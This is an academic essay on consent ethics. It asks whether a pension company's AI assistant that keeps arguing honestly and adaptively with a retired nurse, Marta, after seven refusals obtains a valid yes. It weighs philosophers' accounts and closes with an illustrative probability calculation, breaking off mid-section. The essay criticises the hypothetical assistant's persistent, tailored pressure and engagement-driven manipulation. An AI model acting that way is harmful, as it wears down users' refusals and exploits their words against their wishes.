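# When Does an AI's Repeated Persuasion Make a Person's Eventual Yes Invalid?

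## What a valid yes does, and the case to be judged

Consent is the act by which one person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a stranger who walks into a house is trespassing unless the owner has invited them in. A small gesture can be enough to give consent. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) described barriers to other people's actions that vanish "with but a nod", and philosophers still use Hurd's word "magic" for this effect.

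Doctors, lovers and business partners have long had reason to ask when a yes works this way. Conversational AI systems raise the question in a new form, because a program can ask someone for something, be refused, and return the next day with a better argument built from what the person said while refusing. It can do this many times, at almost no cost to the company that runs it. If the person finally agrees, does that change what the company may do?

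In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) gave three reasons for treating persuasion by generative AI as a new kind of risk. The system can adjust its approach to the user's replies in real time. Long exchanges let influence build up in steps too small to notice. And no human reviews most of the conversations. Their main worry was manipulation, but all three reasons apply equally to a system that argues honestly.

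Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, calls consent valid when it releases someone from their duty not to perform an action, and invalid when the action still breaches that duty. When consent is invalid, a person may have said yes and signed a form, but the other party has no more right to act than before.

Even a valid yes covers an act only under some description. A householder who lets a plumber in to mend the boiler has not let him read her letters. A valid yes also removes only one objection to the act. In an example from Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* (2022), someone rushing to the airport asks to borrow a car and the owner agrees. Taking the car no longer violates the owner's right, but it may still be wrong overall if the trip hardly matters and the owner's family will be stuck without a car for days.

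### The three conditions

The usual account of valid consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out for medicine, requires that the person be competent to decide, have adequate information, and decide voluntarily. Any of these conditions can also fail in an everyday decision, such as whether to hand over a set of car keys.

Suppose a man wants to borrow his neighbour's car, and she hands him the keys an hour after a general anaesthetic, still unsure what day it is. She is not competent, so he does not have her permission. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, describe competence as the ability to deliberate about a choice in light of one's own values and decide on that basis. They think it varies with the task, so someone may be able to choose her clothes but unable to weigh up a clinical trial. Competence does not require choosing sensibly.

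Now suppose she is wide awake, and he tells her he is going to the supermarket when he means to enter the car in a race. Here the information condition fails, though writers disagree about exactly what it requires. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a man called Diego who lets a friend twist his sore neck. The friend knows no more about necks than Diego does, and hurts him. In a second case, an osteopath performs the same twist without telling Diego that she knows it is unsafe. Diego understands equally little both times, yet they judge his consent valid in the friend's case and invalid in the osteopath's, because the osteopath used what she knew to control his decision. Other writers require the person to actually understand the main facts, not just to have had a fair chance to. On either view, a gap in knowledge between the two parties does not by itself invalidate a yes.

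Finally, suppose he gets the keys by threatening to poison her dog. Her yes then fails the condition of voluntariness, which requires that a yes be the person's own choice and not the product of another's control. DeGrazia and Millum describe voluntariness as freedom from another party's *illegitimate* control. So a surgeon who honestly tells a patient that he will die without an operation does not coerce him, even though he has very little choice. She is not the source of the danger, and she is offering to make him better off.

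There is an awkwardness in this third condition. Control comes in degrees, but on DeGrazia and Millum's view consent is either valid or not, so somewhere there has to be a threshold, and they concede that its exact place is a matter of judgment. Not everyone accepts the either-or. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, defend a "partial validity" account for cases in which a person agrees to something with one party because another is coercing them. (When the coercer and the recipient are the same, they report, everyone agrees that the consent is invalid.)

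There is no closed list of things that defeat voluntariness. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, names coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage, then adds "and so on". Undue influence is a legal doctrine that lets a court set aside a gift, contract or will when someone obtained it by overpowering or abusing another person's will. If repeated asking belongs on the list, it is either a form of undue influence or one of the factors Simmons leaves unnamed.

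### Four verdicts

People who feel that something was wrong with a yes may have any of four complaints in mind, each with different consequences.

The most serious is that the yes was invalid. If it was, it never gave permission, and anyone who acts on it acts without consent. The neighbour who threatened the dog, for example, took the car rather than borrowing it.

A yes can also be valid but wrongly obtained. DeGrazia and Millum describe a cancer patient who has refused chemotherapy because of the hair loss and nausea, though his doctors have told him everything relevant. The doctors learn that he has a soft spot for a young colleague of theirs who reminds him of the daughter he never had, so they send her to laugh at his jokes, scold him a little and ask why he is putting off treatment. He agrees because he wants to please her. DeGrazia and Millum hold that the team manipulated him, which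 is wrong unless something weightier justifies it, but that his consent is valid because he still had his options and all the information he needed. Their judgment about validity is contestable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), many medical ethicists think that a manipulated patient's consent is not valid, so people who agree that the doctors acted wrongly could still disagree about whether he validly consented.

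Renzo calls consent "defective" when it releases the other party but leaves behind a duty to apologise, make amends, compensate or explain. He has a different sort of case in mind, in which a father watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car, and silently consents so that the son will not be a thief. But the idea applies easily enough to someone who got a valid yes by means they should not have used.

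The mildest complaint about a yes is that it was valid but unwise. DeGrazia and Millum give the example of a lip piercing that its owner comes to regret, and they quote the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that self-rule must include a right "to decide foolishly". Whether consent is valid doesn't depend on how good the result is, so a yes obtained by deception is invalid even if the thing agreed to would have been the best choice available.

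Last, a yes may be voidable, a term from contract law. A voidable agreement takes effect, and the other party may rely on it, until the person with the right to cancel does so. The law then tries to put both sides back where they started. An invalid yes needs no cancelling, because it never gave permission. Voiding also differs from changing one's mind. A host who tells a guest to leave ends the permission from that moment, but does not turn the previous hour into a trespass. Cancelling a voidable sale, however, undoes the sale itself, so the money has to be returned.

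### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion, pressure

Whether a yes was voluntary depends a good deal on how the other party got it, so the kinds of influence need definitions.

Rational persuasion influences a person by offering reasons and evidence they can weigh, while manipulation exploits biases or emotions, or misleads. El-Sayed and colleagues define both by an AI system's output. Output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Neither definition mentions intention, which is useful because it is unclear what a language model intends. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini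 and colleagues (2024) point out that manipulation may result from a badly specified training objective or a design meant to keep users engaged. A company could therefore run a manipulative assistant without anyone there having decided to manipulate.

Coercion is, roughly, getting someone to agree by threatening to make them seriously worse off than they are, or than they should be. The "should be" covers cases like DeGrazia and Millum's pharmacist, who won't hand over a medicine without a bribe. Paying leaves the patient no worse off than when he walked in, but he should have been given the medicine without a bribe.

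Pressure is influence that makes refusing burdensome, including the burden of having to refuse again. A friend who will sulk for a week is applying pressure, and so is a teenager who asks for a new phone every evening. Philosophers disagree about how pressure relates to manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation lists continual nagging among ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, but shows that it fits the leading theories badly. The parent knows exactly what the teenager wants and how he is trying to get it, so the influence is not hidden. Nagging also does not seem to trick anyone into a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Some philosophers respond by treating manipulation as a kind of pressure that falls between rational persuasion, which exerts none, and coercion, which exerts the most, though most of them claim this only about some manipulation.

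It is clearer to use "manipulation" for influence that gets around a person's reasoning and "pressure" for influence that makes refusing more burdensome for her. This leaves open whether pressure short of a threat can make a yes invalid, which is disputed. Dougherty's account of coerced consent deliberately leaves aside pressure that works by exhausting a person.

These categories describe what an attempt at influence does, so one attempt can fit several of them. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body. Gabriel and colleagues warn that their own categories may overlap. The overlap is hard to avoid when requests are repeated. A sound argument sent for the eighth time still offers a reason to agree, but a person who doesn't want to agree has to refuse for the eighth time.

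### Marta's savings

Marta, a retired nurse, uses an AI assistant that her pension company supplies. It asks her to move her savings into the company's managed fund, a pool of investments that the company runs for a fee. She refuses. Over the next three weeks the assistant makes seven retries, meaning further requests for the same thing after a refusal. It chooses each argument based on her earlier replies. When she says she is afraid of a crash, it next explains how the fund behaves in a crash, and when she says she may need the money in a hurry, it explains how quickly she could withdraw it. She turns down the first six retries and agrees at the seventh, which is the eighth request in all. The assistant says nothing false and makes no threats.

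Suppose also that Marta is fully competent, and that the assistant told her about the fees, the risks and the company's own interest in the sale. Competence and information are then in order, and there is no coercion. That leaves voluntariness, and three features of the case that might bear on it:

- The assistant's *persistence*, meaning the number, spacing and length of its retries.
- Its *adaptive persuasion*, in which each attempt depends on how she answered the last.
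- The *capability gap* between them, meaning the difference in persuasive skill, knowledge and stamina.

The third is easy to overlook because it can exist without anyone doing anything wrong. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022), a paper for designers of software agents, includes among its criteria for consent that the person asking must not have subjugated the person asked. This criterion is separate from those that rule out coercion and misleading statements.

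Each of the assistant's eight messages, taken alone, probably uses only rational persuasion as El-Sayed and colleagues define it. But the messages together may not fit DeGrazia and Millum's examples of persuasion, which are a balanced presentation of the relevant facts and a demonstration of how someone's own reasons bear on an action. The messages are true, but they all favour the fund, so they are not obviously balanced.

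Small changes to the story could matter a great deal. Four variants isolate them:

- **Variant A.** The assistant repeats the same argument every time. The persistence remains and the adaptation is gone.
- **Variant B.** One of the retries reports a real cut in the fund's fees, so Marta has a new fact to consider and a somewhat different offer.
- **Variant C.** Marta had asked the assistant beforehand to challenge her decisions about money and not to give up at the first no.
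- **Variant D.** Marta thinks no better of the fund than she did at the start, and agrees only to end the conversations.

The company may not move Marta's savings without her permission. If her yes is valid, the transfer is a service she has authorised. If it is invalid, the company has moved money it had no right to touch, however well the fund performs afterwards. The question is whether a competent and informed person's yes is still her own choice, and therefore valid, when she first refused and a far more capable persuader kept asking, honestly and without threats, fitting each attempt to her answers until she agreed. Even if Marta's yes is valid, the company may have wronged her in the way it got her agreement, and she may still be entitled to cancel it.

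## Can asking again, by itself, spoil a yes?

Marta's assistant told no lies and made no threats. If her yes is nevertheless invalid, the asking itself must have made it so. An argument that it could have runs like this:

1. A refusal exercises the same authority as a yes.
2. Each retry makes refusing cost more.
3. If someone says yes to escape that cost, and not for the reasons offered, the yes does not release the asker from the duty.
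4. So persistence alone can make consent invalid.

The argument doesn't apply to a person who agrees at the eighth request because the eighth explanation finally made sense to her. But if the argument is sound, a company could be completely honest with its customers and still lack their valid permission.

### What a refusal does

Premise 1 is hard to deny. The savings are Marta's, so she has the authority to decide whether to move them. She uses that authority when she says no as much as when she says yes, because someone who could only agree would have no authority.

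A yes, however, releases the company from its duty not to touch the money, while a no leaves that duty in place. A no does not obviously create a further duty not to ask again. Anyone with the authority to decide can also change her mind, which favours the persistent asker, because if Marta may reconsider, it is unclear why nobody may invite her to.

The premise does establish that Marta has a right to refuse and that she shouldn't be made worse off for using it. The rest of the argument depends only on these two claims.

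### What each retry costs

Each message takes Marta time to read and effort to answer. But she has to read the eighth message whether she agrees or refuses, so the reading time doesn't make refusing more burdensome than agreeing. Refusing does bring a ninth message, which she could avoid by agreeing. If the assistant promised never to raise the fund again whatever she said, and she believed it, her eighth no would be little more burdensome than her first.

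So premise 2 is not quite right. The burden of refusing comes from the prospect of more requests, and the retries so far matter mainly because they lead her to expect more. (They may also have tired her out, which is a separate problem.) If the company had announced at the start that its assistant would keep asking until it got a yes, even her first refusal would have carried this burden.

The burden of repeated asking depends on her circumstances. It is trivial if she can silence the assistant with one tap, but larger if she needs the same assistant to manage her pension payments. It grows further if the assistant adapts its persuasion, because any reason she gives for refusing helps it with its next attempt. She could refuse without giving a reason, but that may feel rude.

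People may be right to feel some obligation when asked for something. Khokhar (2022), in *Address and Response*, argues that requests create "weakish" obligations, which leave the person asked a good deal of discretion but make the two people accountable to each other. He traces these obligations to the value of relationships such as friendship, so it is doubtful that requests from a pension company's software can create any. A user who has chatted with the software for three weeks could easily feel obliged anyway.

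### Agreeing to make it stop

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. The best support for it comes from a pair of cases in *Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019). Someone wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In the first case he threatens to stop coming unless the owner lets him in, and in the second he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000, and the owner gives in both times. Dougherty judges the consent valid in the first case and invalid in the second, although the owner faces the same loss and is equally free in both. The difference is that the owner has a legitimate complaint only about the slander.

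DeGrazia and Millum could accept this in their own terms, since they define voluntariness as freedom from *illegitimate* control. Dougherty turns it into a test, the Complaint Principle. With an exception for some threats by third parties, a person's consent is invalid when:

- they give it only because someone is imposing a penalty on their refusal;
- they have a legitimate complaint against that person for attaching the penalty to their refusal;
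- the complaint concerns the way the penalty changes their incentives.

The penalty does not have to be severe. Dougherty considers and rejects a requirement that it be more than the person could reasonably have put up with. That requirement makes sense when someone pleads duress to excuse harming other people, because we expect people to endure a lot before they do that. Dougherty sees no reason to expect the same endurance of people who are only deciding what others may do to them.

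The penalty doesn't have to be deliberate either. In one of Dougherty's cases, a man knows that he will lose his temper and smash a woman's glasses if she does not let him pinch her, and he warns her out of concern. Her consent to the pinch is still invalid. So it wouldn't help Marta's pension company to show that nobody there meant the retries as pressure.

Dougherty's examples of penalties include broken glasses, slander and a bomb, so applying the principle to nagging extends it. After her first refusal, Marta probably has no legitimate complaint about the prospect of another message, because the company has a fair interest in offering its products. Dougherty allows that a person's own legitimate interests can answer a complaint. For example, you don't wrong me by dating someone I have a crush on, even if I'm heartbroken. By the eighth request in three weeks, with nothing new to report,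 the company's interest is a weak answer to Marta's complaint. The principle doesn't specify how many requests are too many, and Dougherty acknowledges that it "passes the buck" to a separate account of which kinds of pressure are wrong.

This exposes a gap in the four-step argument. The boycott also places a burden on refusing, and the club owner gives in to escape it, yet the consent is valid. Premise 3 therefore needs the condition that the asker had no right to place that burden on refusing. With that condition added, persistence can still spoil a yes without lies or threats, but only where continuing to ask already wrongs the person.

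Khokhar thinks a mere request can wrong someone. In his example, a man asks a woman who works under him for a back rub, adding truthfully that she is free to say no. Khokhar argues that the request wrongs her because it shows a lack of regard for her interests. His argument extends easily to a request made as if seven earlier refusals had never happened.

But a complaint about disrespect may not be the kind that invalidates consent. Dougherty imagines a spouse who threatens the boycott in a way that humiliates the club owner, and a customer who threatens it after promising not to. Both wrong the owner, but the owner's consent is still valid because the complaint is about the humiliation or the broken promise, not the incentives. By the same reasoning, if Marta's company had promised to stop asking and then asked again, she would have a grievance, but the broken promise would not invalidate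 her yes. Her yes would be invalid only if she could also complain that the company had left her no way to end the requests by refusing.

#### How much pressure is enough

Millum (2013) argues in *Consent Under Pressure* that a threat invalidates consent only if it is both illegitimate and strong enough to control the decision. A threat that we could reasonably expect a person to resist is not strong enough. He imagines a robber who says "Your money or I mock you!" Anyone who hands over a wallet in response can hardly claim that the robber forced them to. He also cites a 1962 American case in which the court was willing to assume that a wife had wrongfully threatened to publicise her husband's affair, but still would not say that the prospect of embarrassment had controlled his will.

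One of Millum's cases resembles Marta's. A thoughtful 16-year-old boy has joined an epilepsy study as a healthy volunteer. When asked why, he says his mother will be mad if he doesn't, so "it's easier just to go along with it." Millum thinks his consent is probably valid, provided the researchers have no reason to think he faces anything worse than her annoyance.

So Dougherty and Millum disagree about weak but wrongful pressure, which is the kind that persistence exerts. Millum's threshold is sensible, because without one a person could disown almost any agreement by pointing to some small unfairness in how the other party got it. But whether pressure meets the threshold depends on what we ask the person to resist. One more message is easy to resist, while an unlimited series from something that never tires is harder, and Marta faces that series each time she refuses. Millum could accept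 this and still reach a different verdict for a persistent machine than for a mother who will have forgotten the matter by the weekend.

The threshold is also hard to apply to unusually sensitive people. Ferzan (2018), in *Consent and Coercion*, discusses Joel Feinberg's example of a man who cannot bear to be patted on the back and signs over most of his possessions to someone who threatens to pat him. Most people would laugh at the threat. Feinberg thought the courts might acquit the threatener of a crime and still make him return everything. An assistant that adapts to each user could find sensitivities like this without anyone looking for them.

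#### Sulking

The most detailed argument that everyday pressure can invalidate consent is about people who sulk until their partners agree to sex. In *Sulking into Sex* (2024), Patwardhan gives five conditions that are together enough for coercion that undermines consent. Put in terms of one person who wants something and another who gives in, they are:

- The second person is confident that the first will do a certain thing unless they agree.
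- That thing would wrong them.
- The first person caused this confidence, at least recklessly.
- They agree because they prefer that to facing it.
- Agreeing is a reasonable response.

The typical sulk is long, habitual and full of blame. Patwardhan argues that blaming a partner for a permissible refusal often wrongs them, and that this kind of sulking often meets all five conditions. The argument extends beyond sex. If I sulk for days until my partner lets me paint their office in my favourite colour, I do not have their consent to paint it.

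This is good evidence that pressure can invalidate consent without any explicit threat, but weaker evidence that asking again can do so by itself. In Patwardhan's cases, the wrong starts with the unfair blame, and repetition makes it worse. Marta's assistant has not blamed her for anything.

Marta's case also seems to fail the fifth condition, that agreeing be reasonable. Patwardhan considers agreeing reasonable only if an ordinary person would think it less harmful than holding out or escaping some other way, and only if the pressure has no easy remedy. Moving one's retirement savings to avoid a few messages does not look reasonable, especially if there is a mute button. Marta's yes could still be invalid, because Patwardhan offers the five conditions as sufficient, not necessary.

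Oddly, the test is easier to meet when less is at stake. Suppose an app asks every morning for access to a user's contacts, and she cannot turn the requests off. It may be reasonable for her to say yes just to stop them. So if asking her every day wrongs her, persistence is more likely to spoil her yes than to spoil Marta's.

#### Wearing someone down

Persistence can work because a person expects further requests. It can also tire her until she decides badly, even if she knows the current request is the last.

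Writers on medical consent hold, more broadly, that a person's consent is not voluntary if the asker deprived them of a fair chance to decide. An asker can do this by penalising refusal, distracting the patient, shaming him, exploiting his tiredness or anxiety, or influencing him in ways that leave him out of the decision altogether. In a case from the literature on nudging, a researcher ambushes a public advocate of medical volunteering on live television and asks him to join a trial. The man sees what is happening and is experienced enough to dodge the question, but he is tired and agrees. The ambush does not make refusing any worse for him, since the public would soon have expected an answer anyway. His consent still seems defective, because the researcher trapped him into a hasty decision.

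If that is right, premise 3 leaves out cases where a persistent asker might get an invalid yes by choosing a time when the other person is too worn out to think. It is less clear how far this applies outside medicine. A researcher has a professional duty not to sabotage a volunteer's decision, but nobody expects a shop assistant to wait until a tired customer has rested. A pension provider presumably falls somewhere between the two.

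### The case for letting the yes stand

The simplest objection is that many good decisions begin as refusals. Someone may turn down an operation, a job or a marriage proposal, think about it for a month, and then accept with no regrets. If each refusal made the next yes more suspect, people who decide slowly would find it harder to give valid consent than impulsive people, which seems backwards.

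Repeating a reason also doesn't make it less valid. If the fund's fees are low, they are still low the eighth time the assistant mentions them. Repetition doesn't make an argument stronger either, so if the same words fail seven times and then succeed, we should wonder what changed. The explanation may be innocent, since Marta may have been distracted the first time or misunderstood the third.

The most serious objection is that voiding a considered yes is itself disrespectful. Marta is a competent adult who has told the company what she wants. Telling her that she doesn't really mean it, because she used to say something else, treats her like a child. Ferzan quotes Hurd's description of women who agree to sex because they fear embarrassment or not being asked out again. Hurd calls such choices "pathetic", but suggests that this is because they really are the women's own choices. If we treated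 every bad decision as unfree, we would leave people no room to make mistakes.

These are good objections, but mostly to a claim the argument does not make. Premise 3 does not apply to someone who agreed because the reasons persuaded her, however long they took. And on Dougherty's principle, finding a yes invalid does not insult the person who gave it. When the club owner gives in to a threat of slander, the fault lies with the person who threatened him, since the owner is just as competent and clear-headed as when he gives in to a threatened boycott.

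Ferzan raises an objection that does apply to premise 3. She distinguishes two questions that people confuse when they talk about coercion: whether the pressure left the person with too little choice for her yes to count as hers, and whether the person applying the pressure acted wrongly. Ferzan thinks pestering and whining do not take away anyone's choice. If a woman's boyfriend whined at her until she did something wrong, we would never accept his whining as an excuse for what she did.

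She makes the point with a parent whose teenager begs and sulks until the parent agrees to a trip for ice cream. The parent is still responsible for saying yes, and "I couldn't take it anymore" will not satisfy a partner who asks why they went. But the teenager has behaved badly. He owes an apology, and ideally he would think better of it before he orders. (Patwardhan replies that the example is misleading, because a good parent is supposed to hold out, while partners are not each other's parents.)

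So Ferzan thinks the yes is effective, but that the person who got it by wrongful pressure may not take advantage of it. She compares this to the legal maxim that no one may profit from his own wrong. For her, the pressure need only have contributed to the yes, whereas Dougherty's principle covers people who agree only because of the penalty. That difference would matter a good deal to someone who agreed partly because they believed the arguments and partly because they were fed up.

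Ferzan thinks that whether pestering is wrongful depends on the relationship. She discusses Sarah Conly's example of Cousin Beau, who uses guilt and family loyalty to get money from Grandma for a business venture. Conly thinks Beau is a sleaze but acts within his rights. Ferzan answers that if he pushed hard enough, Grandma could at some point fairly tell him to give the money back. A company has no family ties to draw on, so it would presumably reach that point sooner.

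Of the four complaints that people may have about a yes, Ferzan's verdict falls between "valid but wrongly obtained" and "invalid". It is harsher than the first because the asker is not allowed to go ahead, but milder than the second because the person who gave the yes really did decide.

#### Does argument need permission?

One could still say that Marta's assistant did nothing wrong, because it only argued. Arguing with people is normally a way of respecting them, since it leaves the decision to their judgment.

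In *Asking before Arguing?*, Stevens and Casey take the opposite worry seriously before rejecting most of it. We cannot choose our beliefs directly, so once a person has understood an argument, it may change her mind whether or not she wants it to. But she can choose what she listens to, and an uninvited argument can defeat that choice. Their example is someone who cannot leave a partner because of oppressive laws and so refuses to hear evidence that the partner is unfaithful.

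Stevens and Casey don't think everyone must therefore ask before arguing. Asking "May I give you a reason to change funds?" already influences the listener a little, so the same worry would apply to the question, and eventually to all conversation. They also point out that people who argue present their reasons *as* reasons. This makes an argument more forceful when it does intrude, but it also lets the listener see what is going on, which makes an intrusion less likely. They conclude that argument comes with its own permission structure, but that this structure does not always operate and the arguer sometimes needs consent.

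Repeated requests may be enough to spoil a yes. Marta can refuse to move her savings into the fund without refusing to hear more about it. But if she says "I don't want to discuss this again", she has chosen not to hear more, and another argument overrides that choice, however sound the argument is. A persistent asker can easily treat these two refusals as the same.

The philosopher George Tsai goes further, arguing that rational persuasion can be disrespectful even when the arguments are good. Offering someone reasons may express distrust in her ability to find and weigh them herself, and it may crowd out her own thinking. An assistant that offers an eighth argument does seem to assume that the first seven refusals came from a failure to understand. But this is again a complaint about disrespect. It may show that the assistant should have stopped, but it doesn't show that Marta's yes is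 invalid.

### Could a yes be partly valid?

So far we have treated a yes as either valid or invalid. That fits persistence badly, because nobody thinks there is a sharp line between the fourth request and the fifth. Bajaj and Tomlin argue that consent can be partially valid, which might help here, though they developed their account for coercion by a third party.

In Bajaj and Tomlin's central case, a villain threatens to kill a woman unless she has sex with a certain man. The man knows this and cannot prevent it, and she agrees. Bajaj and Tomlin think he may have sex with her because it will save her life, though it would have been impermissible if she had refused. But they deny that her consent is fully valid. On their view, her consent weakens his duty not to have sex with her without removing it, and the need to save her life outweighs what remains. He still wrongs her. If the villain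 had demanded only that she *say* yes, the man would have no reason to have sex with her, and the weakened duty would be enough to forbid it.

Bajaj and Tomlin credit Dougherty with the idea that consent can be partly valid when the person receiving it used minor coercion to get it. On this view, acting on that consent still wrongs the person who gave it, but less seriously than acting with no consent at all.

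This seems a natural way to think about Marta's case. A yes after two polite reminders might be almost fully valid, and a yes after thirty might be barely valid. If so, the company would still wrong her by moving the money, but less seriously than if it had moved it against her refusal.

On Bajaj and Tomlin's account, however, partly valid consent is never enough by itself to make an act permissible. There must also be a compelling reason to do it, and the company's fees are not one. How Marta said yes might matter. Bajaj and Tomlin think that a sincere request can supply the missing reason, but that "do it if you want, I really don't care" cannot. On that view, a weary "fine, go ahead" would do less to justify the company's act than an instruction that Marta herself wanted it to carry out.

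Patwardhan allows for degrees in another way, by treating consent as all-or-nothing but letting the wrong of acting without it vary. Painting someone's office without valid consent is much less serious than having sex with them without it. This view is simpler, and it may be enough for deciding how large an apology or refund should be. But it doesn't capture the idea that the thirtieth request damages a yes more than the third does.

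### The better arguer

None of these accounts discusses the capability gap much. Suppose a doctor and a salesman are equally good at persuading people. The doctor's patient refuses an operation she needs. Over several visits, the doctor answers each of her objections until she has none left, and she agrees. The salesman does the same with a customer who does not want an investment, and he earns a commission when she gives in.

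A gap in skill does not seem to invalidate a yes by itself. If it did, the patient's consent would be invalid along with the customer's, and so would much of the consent that lay people give to experts. DeGrazia and Millum's neck-twisting cases already suggested the same about a gap in knowledge.

If the doctor had worn the patient down instead of persuading her, being right about the operation would not have given the doctor permission to perform it, so being right is not what makes her consent valid. The salesman's profit motive doesn't by itself make the customer's consent invalid, since everyone who sells anything hopes to profit.

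A more useful question is what each would have argued if the facts had been different. A decent doctor would have used the same skill to talk the patient out of a bad operation, while the salesman would have sold a bad investment anyway. Someone who can win either side of an argument can get agreement whether or not he is right, so the listener has to trust that he chose his side for good reasons. The patient has good grounds to trust the doctor in this way, but the customer has very little reason to trust the salesman.

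This makes the customer's yes a worse guide to what is good for her, but probably not invalid, as long as the salesman told her about the commission. She then knows his motive and can discount what he says or walk away.

The gap matters more for how it affects the other premises. A human salesman gives up an evening for every retry, which puts some limit on how often he will try, but an AI system can ask again with almost no effort, so its user has more reason to expect another request. The persuader's skill also affects what we can reasonably expect a person to resist, which is Millum's test. In a relationship of trust, the stronger party may also have special duties. A doctor may push a patient to face evidence she has been ignoring, if the aim is to help her make her own decision, but may not use the same advantage simply to get the answer the doctor wants. So the gap can be harmless when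 the stronger party uses it to inform someone, but it can still make persistence much harder to excuse.

### The four variants

The table compares the accounts on the four variants of Marta's case. It assumes that the company had no good reason for most of its retries, so she has a legitimate complaint about them. The last row extends the idea of partial validity to cases where the asker applies the pressure.

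| | A: same argument every time | B: a real cut in fees | C: she asked to be challenged | D: she agrees only to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dougherty | Invalid if she agreed only to stop the messages | Valid if the cut persuaded her | Valid, within what she asked for | Invalid |
| Millum | Probably valid | Valid | Valid | Probably valid, unless the pressure was too much to resist |
| Ferzan | Her own choice, but the company may not use it if pestering contributed | Valid and usable if the cut persuaded her | Valid and usable | Her own choice, but the company may not use it |
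| Patwardhan | Conditions probably not met, so no verdict | No objection | No objection | No verdict, unless giving in was reasonable |
| Partial validity | Weakened if she agreed to stop the messages | Fully valid if the cut persuaded her | Fully valid | Weakened, and not enough to act on |

Variant B is the least disputed, because lower fees give the company something new to tell her. But that justifies only the message that reports the fee cut. If that message was the third retry and she refused, the company needs another justification for the four that followed.

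In variant C, Marta has no complaint about being asked again after her first no, because she told the assistant not to give up there. In Dougherty's example, a colleague kicks someone under the table to stop him falling asleep in an important meeting, and this doesn't wrong him because he would have authorised it. But Marta's instruction hardly covers a seventh no, and a request to have her decisions challenged is not obviously a request to hear sales arguments for the company's own fund. She can also withdraw the instruction, and then she is in the same position as anyone else who has refused.

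In Variant A, the assistant repeats the same message instead of fitting its arguments to Marta's answers. For Millum, this is probably more innocent than the original case, because the same message is easier to ignore the eighth time. It may be worse on Dougherty's principle, because a company with nothing new to say has less excuse for asking again. And if Marta had already rejected the argument seven times, she is more likely to have agreed just to make the requests stop.

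The sharpest disagreement is over variant D, where the question is whether weak but wrongful pressure is enough to bar the company from acting on Marta's yes. Under Millum's threshold, the company could probably move the money, just as the researchers can enrol the teenager. Dougherty and Ferzan would forbid the transfer for different reasons, and partial validity would also rule it out. Given what Marta has at stake and how easily the company could have stopped asking, it is hard to see why the company should get the benefit of the doubt. The reason for forbidding the transfer would still matter to an innocent third party, such as a bank that carries it out without knowing how the company got her agreement. If Marta's yes is invalid, the bank has moved her money without her permission, even if nobody would blame it. If Ferzan is right that she really did decide, the bank seems to have done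 nothing wrong, and only the company has to give the money back.

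## What a late yes shows about what a person wants

The verdicts on variant D all assume that Marta agreed only to end the conversations, but her pension company doesn't know why she agreed. It has a log of seven refusals followed by a yes, and the log would look the same if the eighth message had convinced her. So anyone applying Dougherty's principle or Millum's threshold to a real case has to first work out what the yes is evidence of.

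The company would like Marta's late yes to be evidence of *endorsement*, meaning her own settled judgment in favour of the transfer. A yes can be valid without endorsement, as the club owner's is when he gives in to the threatened boycott. Endorsement matters here because if Marta favours the transfer, she is much less likely to have agreed just to stop the messages.

### The arithmetic of repeated asking

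A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a customer who endorses the fund says yes to each request with probability r = 0.6, because she is sometimes busy or wants to think. A customer who does not endorse it says yes with probability q = 0.1, perhaps out of politeness or inattention, or to be left alone. Suppose also that nobody's wishes change and that each answer is independent of the earlier ones.

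Imagine first a manager who learns only that a customer agreed at some point within n requests. The chance of at least one yes in n requests is one minus the chance of n refusals, so the likelihood ratio for endorsement is:

(1 − (1 − r)^n) / (1 − (1 − q)^n)

With a single request, customers who want the fund are 6.0 times as likely to say yes as customers who do not. The ratio for saying yes at least once falls to 3.5 with three requests, 1.8 with eight and 1.1 with twenty. By the twentieth request, 88% of the customers who do not want the fund will have said yes at least once, so a yes hardly distinguishes them from the customers who do.

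Now imagine an auditor who reads the whole log. If the first yes came at request k, she sees k − 1 refusals and then a yes, and the ratio is:

(r/q) × ((1 − r)/(1 − q))^(k − 1)

The yes multiplies the odds of endorsement by 6, but each refusal before it multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The log as a whole therefore multiplies the odds by 6 if the yes comes at the first request, 2.7 at the second, 1.2 at the third, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.02 at the eighth. When the yes comes at the fourth request or later, the log lowers the odds of endorsement.

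If half of 1,000 customers endorse the fund, 300 endorsers and 50 non-endorsers agree at the first request. Another 120 endorsers and 45 non-endorsers agree at the second. By the eighth, less than one endorser has yet to agree, but about 239 non-endorsers remain, and about 24 of them now say yes.

The manager, who knows only that the customer agreed within eight requests, puts the chance that she endorses the fund at 64%, while the auditor, who knows that she agreed at the eighth, puts it at 2%. Even if nine in ten customers had endorsed the fund to begin with, the auditor's figure would be only about 16%. A company that keeps the final answers but deletes the refusals therefore loses the best evidence that its customers don't endorse what they bought.

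### How far to trust these numbers

The 0.02 is the least trustworthy figure because it treats each of the seven refusals as independent evidence. One problem with this is that some people who endorse a proposal take longer to say so than others. Suppose half the endorsers are cautious and say yes to any given request with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6. The ratio for a first yes at the eighth request is then 0.45, because almost all the quick endorsers have already agreed and those who remain are cautious. The late yes still counts against endorsement, but only mildly. This partly answers the worry that slow deciders would struggle to give a yes that anyone believes.

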